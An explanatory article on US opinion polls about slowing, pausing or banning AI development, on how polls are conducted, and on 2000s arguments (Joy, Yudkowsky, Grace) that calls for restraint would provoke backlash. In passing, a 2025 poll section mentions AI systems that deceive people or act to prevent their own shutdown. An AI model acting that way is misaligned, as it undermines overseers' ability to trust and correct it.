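# Polls on slowing AI development and the 2000s fear of public backlash

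## What does slowing AI mean, and what can a poll measure?

Polls on slowing AI development are surveys of public views on the speed of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and on whether companies or governments should slow, pause, regulate or ban some of it. Pollsters have run many of them since early 2023, mostly in the United States. The results bear on an older dispute over whether to call for restraint, meaning any deliberate slowing, pausing or halting of AI development. In the 2000s, most people who worried about advanced AI rejected such calls, partly because they feared that the calls themselves would provoke a backlash, with the public laughing at the people who made them or turning against them.

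Majorities in the recent polls seem to contradict that fear, but how strongly they do so depends on what respondents agreed to and who they were.

### Too fast, slower, paused, regulated, banned

Saying that AI is developing too quickly is a judgement about its current pace, and it does not imply support for any particular remedy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a typical question from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Respondents could say that AI technology in the United States is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Someone who answers "too quickly" may think that laws have not kept up with AI and want Congress to act faster, or may be thinking of chatbots in classrooms and have no view about the laboratories that build them.

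Shortly before the polls began, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defined slowing AI broadly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Her definition includes a general slowdown, such as one caused by a fall in funding, a shift of people and money away from the riskiest work, and a halt to whole categories of work until researchers have strong confidence in their safety. Under this definition, a respondent who wants investment to move from ever larger models into medical AI wants slowing, though total spending on AI might not fall at all. In ordinary usage, slowing has a narrower meaning, that development continues at a lower speed.

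A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to some kinds of AI development, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

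The drafters added that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Nine days later, staff at the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people could keep using systems already on the market and that the request concerned very few developers. They suggested that the amount of computation in a training run could determine what the pause covered. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that it covered only future systems stronger than GPT-4, not all AI development.

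Much of this precision did not reach the public. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that work on existing systems could continue, but the story's web address contains "6-month ban". That April, the polling firm YouGov tried several versions of a question about the letter. The shortest asked only whether people were for or against pausing "some kinds of AI development" for six months. It didn't mention GPT-4, so respondents had to imagine for themselves which kinds of development would pause.

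Specialists had the same trouble with the word. In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose community takes AI risk seriously, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorted the positions into a simple pause of about six months, a "surgical" pause timed for just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause that lasts until a regulator is in place, a total stop, and no pause. Many of the debaters had signed the March letter, which called for a simple pause, but the organisers could find nobody to argue for one. The signers had wanted to show support for one of the other positions. If experts who wanted different policies could sign the same letter, a "support" percentage from the general public must cover at least as wide a range of views.

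In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) thought that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that lacked details meant little, and proposed an international agreement that would not restrict existing systems or academic research on them. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends dropping the word "pause". It argues that a permanent global moratorium would require the great powers to agree and to enforce the agreement, perhaps by threat of force, while a single country could slow AI with familiar kinds of safety rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a short pause within the United States, where most frontier development takes place, from a long-term moratorium that would still permit narrow AI for biology and medicine.

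A ban forbids a class of systems or uses. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A ban with such conditions works much like a pause with no end date, so the choice between the two words is partly a matter of tone.

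Regulation, the widest of these terms, covers any rules that a government enforces on how companies build, test, sell or use AI, and many such rules would not slow AI development. The March letter listed several kinds of regulation alongside the pause: new regulatory agencies, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm. Supporters of restraint sometimes combine regulation and prohibition, as the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) does in its title. The institute has called for both.

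A person can hold one of these opinions without the others. A nurse might think AI is moving too fast and want hospitals to test every system before using it, but oppose any ban in the hope that AI will lead to new drugs. Someone else might be content with the pace of everyday AI and still want a law against building machines smarter than people.

Survey evidence suggests that support for slowing AI and support for banning it overlap but are not the same. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 US adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, conducted between May and July 2023. It built a score for slowing from three statements about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development, and a score for banning from three statements about smarter-than-human AI, the data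 centres needed to train it, and sentient machines. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The correlation between the two scores was 0.64, which means they share about 41% of their variation.

Supporters of bans and supporters of slowing also differed somewhat. In the model that used only demographic traits and familiarity with AI, conservatives and people with high incomes were more likely to favour bans, but neither trait predicted support for slowing. Even this careful design mixes support for slowing with support for government regulation, since two of the three slowing statements mention regulation. A respondent who wanted slower AI but distrusted government would have had trouble answering them.

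### From answers to a population estimate

Pollsters question a sample of adults and infer from the answers what all adults think. Polling methods differ mainly in how people enter the sample.

Researchers recruit a probability-based panel at random. In the United States, they usually draw random addresses from the postal service's nearly complete list of homes and write to the residents, inviting them to take surveys regularly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. They know each address's chance of being selected, but not the chance that a person who receives the letter will join. AP-NORC uses a panel of this kind.

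An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers, who join through social media advertisements, through websites that reward people for answering questions, or on their own. YouGov uses one and corrects for self-selection by "sample matching". For its April 2023 poll of 1,000 citizens, it drew a random sample from a large census survey and then selected panel members who resembled the people in that sample. The AIMS survey also used commercial online panels, with recruitment targets for age, education, race, gender, income and region. Bullock and colleagues call their data "nationally representative", meaning that the sample matches the census on those traits.

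Both kinds of poll then apply weights. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, but a sample of 1,000 contains only 300 of them. The pollster counts each younger respondent as 1.67 people and each older one as 0.71, which restores the even split. If 50% of the younger group and 70% of the older group want slower AI, the raw figure is 64% and the weighted figure is 60%. Weighting corrects only the imbalances the pollster knows about. If the people who join online panels like technology more than others of the same age and schooling, the estimate stays wrong after weighting.

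The margin of error describes how far an estimate would bounce around if the pollster repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the usual margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

and about 19 samples in 20 will land within that distance of the true figure. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. AP-NORC's September 2026 survey questioned 2,140 adults, for whom the formula gives 2.1 points, but the centre reports 2.9. Weighting and the design of the panel account for most of such gaps, since they make each interview worth less than an interview in a simple random sample; a margin of 2.9 points is what about 1,140 such interviews would give. Comparing polls adds more uncertainty. If two surveys each have a margin of 3 points, the margin on the change between them is about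 4.2, so a rise of 3 points from one year to the next may be noise.

The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel lacks. The Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* notes that the margin for such a sample has to rest on modelling assumptions instead. YouGov's first poll on the pause had 20,810 respondents, enough for a margin below one point under the formula, but a sample that large can still be biased.

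In June and July 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, and compared the results with 28 figures from government records and high-quality federal surveys. The average error was 2.6 points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. Pew attributed much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents" who say yes to nearly everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability-based panels. Such respondents would inflate support for a pause in AI development, or for its opposite, whichever the question asked them to agree with.

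All three random panels had their own weakness, overstating turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that politically engaged people are more willing to join. Pew's test also can't be applied directly to opinions about AI, because its researchers could check answers about voting or benefits against a record, but no government agency counts the people who want AI slower.

### What a percentage leaves out

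A perfectly drawn sample can still mislead about how much the answers matter to the people who gave them.

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting. Someone asked what their house needs might mention only milk, but truthfully say yes if asked whether it needs batteries. Poll questions about AI risk prompt people in the same way, so the share who express concern is weak evidence of how many were thinking about AI beforehand.

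Issue priority is how a person ranks an issue against others. A voter who favours slower AI but cares more about food prices may still choose a candidate who opposes slowing it.

A pseudo-opinion is an answer that someone with no view makes up on the spot. *Other problems with polls*, an online psychology text, describes an experiment in which George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati asked people about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third of them took a side. Some people who had never heard of the letter may have given pseudo-opinions about a six-month pause. Others may have answered sensibly from settled views about technology companies, and nobody can tell the two apart from the percentage alone.

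### From Joy's essay to the polls

The dispute and the polls lie more than two decades apart:

- April 2000: Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued for relinquishment, a decision never to develop a technology judged too dangerous.
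- May 2000 onwards: Critics rejected the idea. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an early reply on the website Extropy.org, dismissed Joy's thoughts on the subject as "unrealistic". The rejection lasted. Grace could still write in December 2022 that people worried about extinction from AI had historically dismissed or ignored proposals to slow it.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and large numbers of people used a capable AI system for the first time.
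- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published its letter, which drew more than 27,000 signatures by early May. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the signatories.
- April 2023 onwards: YouGov asked Americans about a pause within weeks of the letter. The AIMS survey followed that summer, and by September 2026 AP-NORC was finding that most adults thought AI was developing too quickly.

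People who feared a backlash in the 2000s were predicting what the public would do when someone called for restraint. Pollsters collect answers to questions that most respondents did not raise themselves. Did the public react as feared, and can polls show whether it did?

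## What did people fear in the 2000s if someone called for restraint?

The decade's first prominent call for restraint came from inside the computer industry, in an essay by Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. When the essay reached news-stands in March, Markoff (2000) remarked that Joy had departed from the industry's usual optimism. That October, Dixon (2000) summarized the essay for newspaper readers in *Manifest Technology* as a warning that the technologies Joy had named could make humans an endangered species.

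Joy's case began with self-replication. A nuclear bomb explodes once, and making it takes rare materials and large plants. An engineered microbe or a tiny robot that copies itself could spread from a single release, and making one might take little more than knowledge, which small groups can acquire. Joy also feared that intelligent robots would displace people, which brought advanced AI into his argument. He doubted that anyone could build adequate defences, and concluded that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States, which had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons. He wanted a system to verify compliance, and a code of conduct for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath.

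In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil warned that every college biotechnology laboratory might become able to create self-replicating pathogens. He still rejected Joy's call to relinquish whole areas such as nanotechnology, the building of devices at the scale of molecules. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that these developments were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* argues that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are fairly easy to detect, so they had little hope of stopping every company and hidden group from working on something smaller. It adds that many of the world's six billion people badly needed the medical benefits, and calls relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and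 relinquishment by force a "frightening dystopia".

These objections concern whether a ban would hold and what people would lose from it. They would apply even if the public strongly supported Joy's proposal.

### Yudkowsky's case against calling for restraint

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave a fuller reply, much of it about the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote this nearly book-length work for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued against trying to stop AI, even though he thought that AI might improve itself far past the human level, perhaps very quickly, and that most careless designs would then wipe out humanity. He used "Friendly AI" for an AI that would go on benefiting people however capable it became.

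Yudkowsky argued that AI gets easier to build as computers get faster, because computation can stand in for insight. Making an AI Friendly does not get easier in the same way, because it depends on understanding and design. He therefore thought that holding back research while computers kept improving would let more people build a dangerous AI without helping anyone build a safe one. He also wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI could help people manage nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make AI safer.

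Public opinion mattered because it could change these speeds. Approval might help, for instance by bringing donations to nonprofit projects, which he hoped would be more careful. He wrote that disapproval would most probably come from a "technophobic panic reaction".

Earlier in the same chapter, he gave an example of how he thought fear affects judgement. Suppose one policy brings a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction, and a supposed 5% chance of escaping all danger. Another brings a definite 20% risk of extinction. The first policy ends in extinction with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, more than four times the figure for the second. People who find any risk of extinction unacceptable may still prefer the first, because only it offers a chance of no risk. Yudkowsky explained the appeal of relinquishment similarly, saying that people who learn of a threat run the other way when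 a small change of course would serve them better.

Yudkowsky expected a frightened public to get bad rules. Almost every proposal he had heard resembled Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, with some "unbreakable" feature to restrain the machine. Such rules assume an AI that wants to rebel. He thought designers had to build an AI with no such wish, and that if it ever stopped wanting to be Friendly, people had already lost. Lawmakers would probably treat the features he considered essential as loopholes to close. One such feature was the AI's ability to revise its own goals when its programmers had made a mistake.

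He also argued that a law requiring Friendliness would be hard to enforce even if the public did not panic. Nanotechnologists had proposed that self-replicating devices encrypt their blueprints so that a copying error would scramble them, and an inspector could check whether a device did this. Nobody could check in the same way whether programmers had avoided fooling themselves about an AI's goals. He compared such a law to one requiring well-structured code, because programmers who did not understand the idea would produce something that only looked right. He thought a review board would help only where a leading project was less competent than the board, and that the board would also impose its ideas on all the other projects.

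Yudkowsky argued that a public backlash would hurt safety work along with the rest of the field. If people came to think of AI as evil, they would have little patience for anyone who proposed to build a good one, and Friendly AI would be "tarred with the same brush". An "us vs. them" attitude would also make his theory harder to explain to academics and companies. He thought a campaign that stressed only realistic dangers would do limited damage, mostly to funding, but he considered it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a campaign would exist.

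Finally, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if the campaign succeeded. Joy had written that "we" must give up the dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity has no such unity. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the computing power on a chip, would continue, putting AI within reach of noncompliant nations, then smaller factions, then a lone hacker, until eventually people could create it by accident. He challenged anyone who thought a worldwide halt to computing was feasible to try worldwide nuclear disarmament first, as a test. He also argued that a ban would stop academics from spreading ideas about Friendliness, drive AI projects out of public view, and "hand the advantage to noncompliant nations or factions", which would probably care less about safety.

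That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that computing power keeps spreading whatever governments do. The companies that train the most capable models of the 2020s need enormous data centres, so lone hackers have not been able to compete with them. Other countries could, so the worry about handing them the lead remains.

The predictions about the public have weaker support. Yudkowsky reasoned from psychology and offered no survey or worked example of a public panic that had produced bad rules. The closest he came to evidence was a remark that technophobia had "defeated hard numbers" in clearer engineering questions, which he did not name. He also had a project to promote. Instead of regulation or relinquishment, he recommended "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one prefers, and he suggested supporting the Singularity Institute. The strategy does have an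 advantage, since every donor helps a little, while a campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass one.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky (2008) turned this advantage into a general scheme in a chapter for the volume by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter had existed in draft since 2006. It sorts proposals for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

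- A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to accomplish a specific task.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group to act in a certain way. The group might be a legislature, a country's voters or the members of the United Nations.
- A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a single defector or a small group can defeat it with catastrophic results.

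Yudkowsky wrote that speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, while slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting or relinquishing a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible because raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than pushing through a global political change.

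He compared the failure of unanimous strategies to dealing cards from a deck, because whoever keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. If each new AI project carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100 projects without one would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. For 300 projects it would be about 5%. A ban that most developers obeyed would reduce the number of projects, but those that continued would still add to the risk.

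Whether a careful majority is enough depends on how much harm one AI can do. If the first powerful AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself, laws could work roughly as they do against ordinary crime, and some failures would be tolerable. Yudkowsky mentioned laws that would make researchers report their safety strategies or punish those whose systems caused damage. But if the first AI to pass some threshold could wipe out humanity, a careful majority could not protect anyone from a careless minority. He thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were more likely, so he focused on making the first such AI Friendly. By the same reasoning, one success might be enough, since a Friendly AI built first might be able to stop hostile ones from appearing.

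Yudkowsky's scheme leaves some room for restraint, which it rates "difficult" rather than "impossible". He advised readers to ask how much latitude people really have to speed up or slow down each technology. He also listed what a majoritarian strategy needs: decades of work, a movement that grows into a recognised political force, some luck, and "the public's prior willingness to hear". Polls can provide some evidence of that willingness.

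Whether a halt is a majoritarian or a unanimous strategy also depends on who could build a dangerous AI. If anyone with a laptop could, a halt would need the cooperation of all of humanity. If only a handful of companies could, it would need the cooperation of the governments that control those companies and the chips they buy. Those governments might never agree, but arms control treaties have sometimes solved ordinary diplomatic problems of this kind. The scheme also fits a temporary halt badly. A few years of delay might be worth having even if a defector eventually ended it, but the card-dealing argument gives no value to the time before the bad card.

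### Ridicule, panic, guilt by association and futility

The reactions that people feared differ in who would react and in what they would react against, so different evidence bears on each.

| Fear | Who would react, and against what | Evidence that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | The public or AI researchers would laugh at the people calling for restraint | Polls on whether the concern seems reasonable; how the press and colleagues treat the advocates |
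| Panic | The public would turn against AI itself and demand crude rules | Polls on which remedies people want; the laws that follow |
| Guilt by association | Donors, academics or AI developers would turn against safety research | Funding, recruitment, and relations between safety researchers and companies |
| Futility | No hostile reaction is needed; somebody builds the technology anyway | Whether countries and companies keep to agreements |

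Ridicule is the least documented of these fears, and few texts from the decade state it outright as a reason for keeping quiet. In 2001 Yudkowsky feared the opposite, that the public would take the danger seriously and act on it badly. But technologists did ridicule calls for restraint. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* accuses Joy of a "public show of ignorance" and compares his plan to something from the most blinkered hippies of the 1960s. Yudkowsky called people who opposed technology "Luddites". Anyone in these circles who was thinking of joining Joy could expect similar ridicule from their friends.

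A related worry was embarrassment among colleagues. In the 2006 draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky speculated about why so few AI researchers discussed safety. He suggested that the field had made large promises, failed in public, and then made talk of human-level machines taboo. Anyone who claimed to be working on Friendly AI seemed to be boasting that their own system was powerful enough to need it. This worry would have discouraged safety researchers whether or not they wanted AI to slow down.

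The clearest statement of a fear of ridicule dates from after the 2000s. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected an attempt to slow research through regulation to make AI researchers see the safety community as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". He also predicted that the effort would fail for lack of support, because voters, like politicians and businesses, favour scientific research and new technology for creating jobs and curing diseases. Pollsters can directly test this claim about voters, but it is not a prediction of public ridicule.

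The fears of ridicule and panic imply nearly opposite poll results. A poll in which most adults want slower AI counts against the idea that they would laugh at the proposal, or that they love technology too much to consider it. It doesn't count against the fear of panic, since Yudkowsky expected the public to agree that AI was dangerous. Panic would show in the remedies people chose, for example if they demanded machines with unbreakable laws and didn't care whether the laws worked. Even then, a pollster's list of options limits what respondents can demand. In 2001, Yudkowsky used the word "backlash" for public hostility to human cloning, and he thought this hostility might keep cloning rare. It would have helped the people calling for restraint.

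The fear of guilt by association has two versions. In the 2001 version, a public that disliked AI would also dislike safety research, and donors and academics would keep their distance. In the later version, the dislike would come from AI companies. Grace cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who summarized the case against slowing AI. One point in his summary was that agitating for a slowdown would amount to "defecting" against AI developers, who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously. Opinion polls can provide some evidence about the public version if they include questions about trust in safety researchers, but they provide almost none about the companies.

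The claim that restraint would be futile is about coordination, which opinion polls cannot test. Even if 90% of Americans wanted a permanent end to AI research, that would not show whether the government would act, whether China would follow, or whether a secret laboratory would continue. At most, a poll could remove one obstacle by showing that voters would not punish a government that tried.

Much of the strength of the other fears also comes from the belief that a call for restraint would be futile. Someone who thinks the call might succeed can put up with some mockery or awkwardness with colleagues, but someone certain it will fail has no reason to. This may be why writers of the period could dismiss restraint without finding out what the public thought about it.

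### Why slowing AI still looked hopeless in 2022

People kept making the early arguments after the 2000s. By December 2022 Grace had spent months asking people why they did not try to slow AI, and had a long list of answers. Some closely matched the arguments of 2001: the United States would slow down and less careful countries would not, the friendliest companies would listen while reckless ones reached advanced AI first, and ignorant regulators would write bad rules. Others were more emotional. Some people found it painful to look like Luddites, and some immediately thought of sabotage or terrorism and dropped the subject. Grace also agreed with an observation that the topic was close to taboo.

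One belief on the list was that coordination was futile because it would require convincing a massive number of people that AI was dangerous. It was practically impossible to convince AI professors, the argument went, "let alone any real fraction of humanity". People who held this belief were assuming that ordinary people are harder to persuade than professors.

Grace cited precedents against the claim that restraint was futile. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers in recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain experiments. Scientists in very different countries have barely pursued human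 cloning, though Grace knew of no explicit agreement between those countries. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2001 that cloning has little effect on society while it stays rare, so keeping it rare is enough, whereas a single powerful AI could change everything. Grace's precedents show that countries can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but not that a ban can stop everyone.

Grace also questioned whether countries must race. In one of her simple games, two players each decide whether to build AI. Building costs 1 unit, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, and any building carries a chance p of destroying everything, which costs each player 10. If the other side holds off, building pays

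−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p

while holding off pays nothing, so building is worthwhile only if p is below 45%. If the other side builds, holding off always costs 10 and joining in costs 1 + 10p, so joining in is the lesser loss until p reaches 90%. Between those values each player does best by copying the other, and if both hold off, neither has a reason to start. Grace's own example uses a 50% chance of doom.

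The result depends on numbers that Grace made up. The typical machine learning researcher in the survey she cited put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, and at that level building is the better choice in her game. But her payoffs make extinction no worse than losing an ordinary contest. If extinction meant losing 200 units, the risk above which building alone stops being the better choice would fall from 45% to about 4%, and holding off would again be better against a rival who held off. Grace concluded only that it is far from obvious that countries are in an arms race, and that conclusion still holds.

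Grace and the Yudkowsky of 2001 saw ignorant regulators differently mostly because they had different goals. He wanted a particular kind of AI to arrive first, so clumsy rules that hampered its designers could be fatal. Grace was considering a slowdown across a broad area, and she thought regulators who understand little about a field slow it down every day, usually without meaning to. Whether crude public demands would do harm therefore depends on whether there is a careful project worth protecting from them.

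In reply to the claim about persuasion, Grace said she could not remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including many Uber drivers, and that a make-up artist had once given her a long rant on the dangers of advanced AI. She guessed that the immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI safety community, especially on Twitter. This is mostly one person's anecdotes, and people being polite to a passenger or customer tend to agree. Grace called her view a weak guess, and added that a skim of the surveys then available suggested "substantial though not overwhelming public concern about AI in the US". She thought most people might not need convincing that there was a problem, though they did not seem to consider it the most pressing one.

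## What have polls found about the pace of AI?

Early American polls on AI mostly asked whether people approved of it, not how fast it should develop. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019. According to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, respondents read a definition of AI and five examples of its use, chosen at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis, before rating their support for developing it. Of the respondents, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and 10% did not know. Support was 57% among people with a four-year degree and 29% among those with a high school education or less.

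GovAI also asked about a much more capable kind of AI, which its *High-level machine intelligence* defines as machines that perform almost every economically relevant task better than the median person. 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or did not know. A larger share, 34%, expected it to harm humanity in the long run, including 12% who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

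These figures don't show how many people wanted slower AI in 2018, because a supporter might have wanted gradual development and an opponent might just have disliked the idea. GovAI came closer to the question of pace with the statement "AI is a technology that requires careful management". About 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the result was almost the same when the statement mentioned robots, or both AI and robots.

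Five years later, GovAI repeated the statement in a YouGov survey of 4,000 Americans, conducted between 17 January and 8 February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. *Preliminary Survey Results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reported that agreement had risen from 83% to 91%, and the share who "totally" agreed from 52% to 71%. The share answering "I don't know" fell by six points, so much of the eight-point rise probably came from people who previously had no view. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledged that the statement invites agreement. Few people would say any technology should be managed carelessly, so the change over time is more informative than the 91%.

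For the same project, the polling firm Deltapoll questioned 9,350 adults in ten European countries in January and February 2023, including 3,144 in the United Kingdom and smaller samples in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and elsewhere. Across the ten countries, 92% agreed that AI needs careful management. In the European Commission's 2017 Eurobarometer survey, 88% of almost 28,000 people agreed with a similar statement that covered robots as well as AI. The European figures suggest that American caution is not unusual, but they provide little evidence about how fast people want AI to develop.

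### The change in 2023

Americans became more worried about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in a survey that began on 31 July 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%, and the share who felt both equally fell from 46% to 36%.

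The best-known early figure on slowing AI comes from a poll for the launch of the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a cautious approach to AI. YouGov questioned 1,001 voters online for the institute from 18 to 21 July 2023. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up.

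Other accounts of the poll give different pairs of numbers. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists two questions. In one, after reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". In the other, 72% wanted to slow the development and deployment of AI, and 12% wanted both to go more quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* also reported 82% to 8%. The institute's announcement may therefore have combined the 72% from one question with the 8% from the other. The announcement was not carefully checked, since it also gives both 83% and 86% for the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. In every version, far more people wanted slower AI than faster AI.

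Comparison with Pew gives little sign that the institute's sample was unusually worried, even though the institute is a campaigning organisation. In its poll, 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% mainly excited, a ratio of about three to one. Pew began interviewing ten days after that poll ended and found a ratio of about five to one, although many of its respondents said they were equally concerned and excited. The institute is more likely to have influenced the results through the questions, most of which did not offer the option of leaving the pace unchanged. A Public First poll from the same year, listed by AI Impacts, did offer that option, and 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it.

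The Sentience Institute, a research group, asked about the current pace of AI development in its AIMS survey that same summer. It reported that 49% thought the pace was too fast, 30% thought it was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were not sure.

The same survey found larger numbers in favour of action against AI:

- 71% supported public campaigns to slow AI development, and 71% supported government regulation that slows it.
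- 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, an idea for which YouGov had already found wide support in April.
- 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans.
- 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans.

Oddly, more people would ban smarter-than-human AI than thought AI was moving too fast. Some may have been content with chatbots but not with a machine that outthinks everyone. People who tend to agree with survey questions may also have inflated support for the policies. In AIMS, 71% supported regulation that slows AI when asked if they supported it, but 37% opposed it when asked if they opposed it. These add up to 108%, so at least some of the support came from how the question was worded.

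### Superhuman AI in 2025

Most poll questions about the pace of AI leave respondents to decide what "AI" means. In 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute published a survey that defined the hypothetical systems it asked about. For the survey, the firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), defines "expert-level AI" as systems that pursue complex goals on their own and match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks.

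According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, bringing the total to 64%. For expert-level AI, the figures were 17% and 40%. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible.

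The institute released the poll alongside its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which gave it an interest in the result. Before answering, respondents read a description saying that many researchers expect superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks". The description also mentioned "enormous benefits", and 67% of respondents rated solving major scientific problems a good reason to build superhuman AI. The poll therefore measures what people think after a short briefing, which may be closer to their considered opinion than an answer about an undefined "AI" but is further from what they ordinarily think.

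People who scored higher on a test of what AI can already do were more cautious. Among the 24% of respondents with the highest scores, 72% wanted superhuman AI either never or only once it was safe. Among the 15% with the lowest scores, 49% did. Part of this gap may come from the test itself. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people or act to prevent its own shutdown, so their scores partly reflect how dangerous they think AI is. People who described their knowledge as advanced or expert were much more enthusiastic about AI, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

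Respondents also rated several approaches to advanced AI one at a time. Support was 73% for "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% for an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, even though a pause would stop development rather than slow it. They may have thought either would be better than the present course. So the 64% measures how many people find a pause acceptable, and fewer may prefer it to all the alternatives.

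### Asking directly about speed in 2026

By 2026 several pollsters were asking whether AI was moving too fast. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its probability-based panel from 17 to 23 February 2026 and published the results in June in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure.

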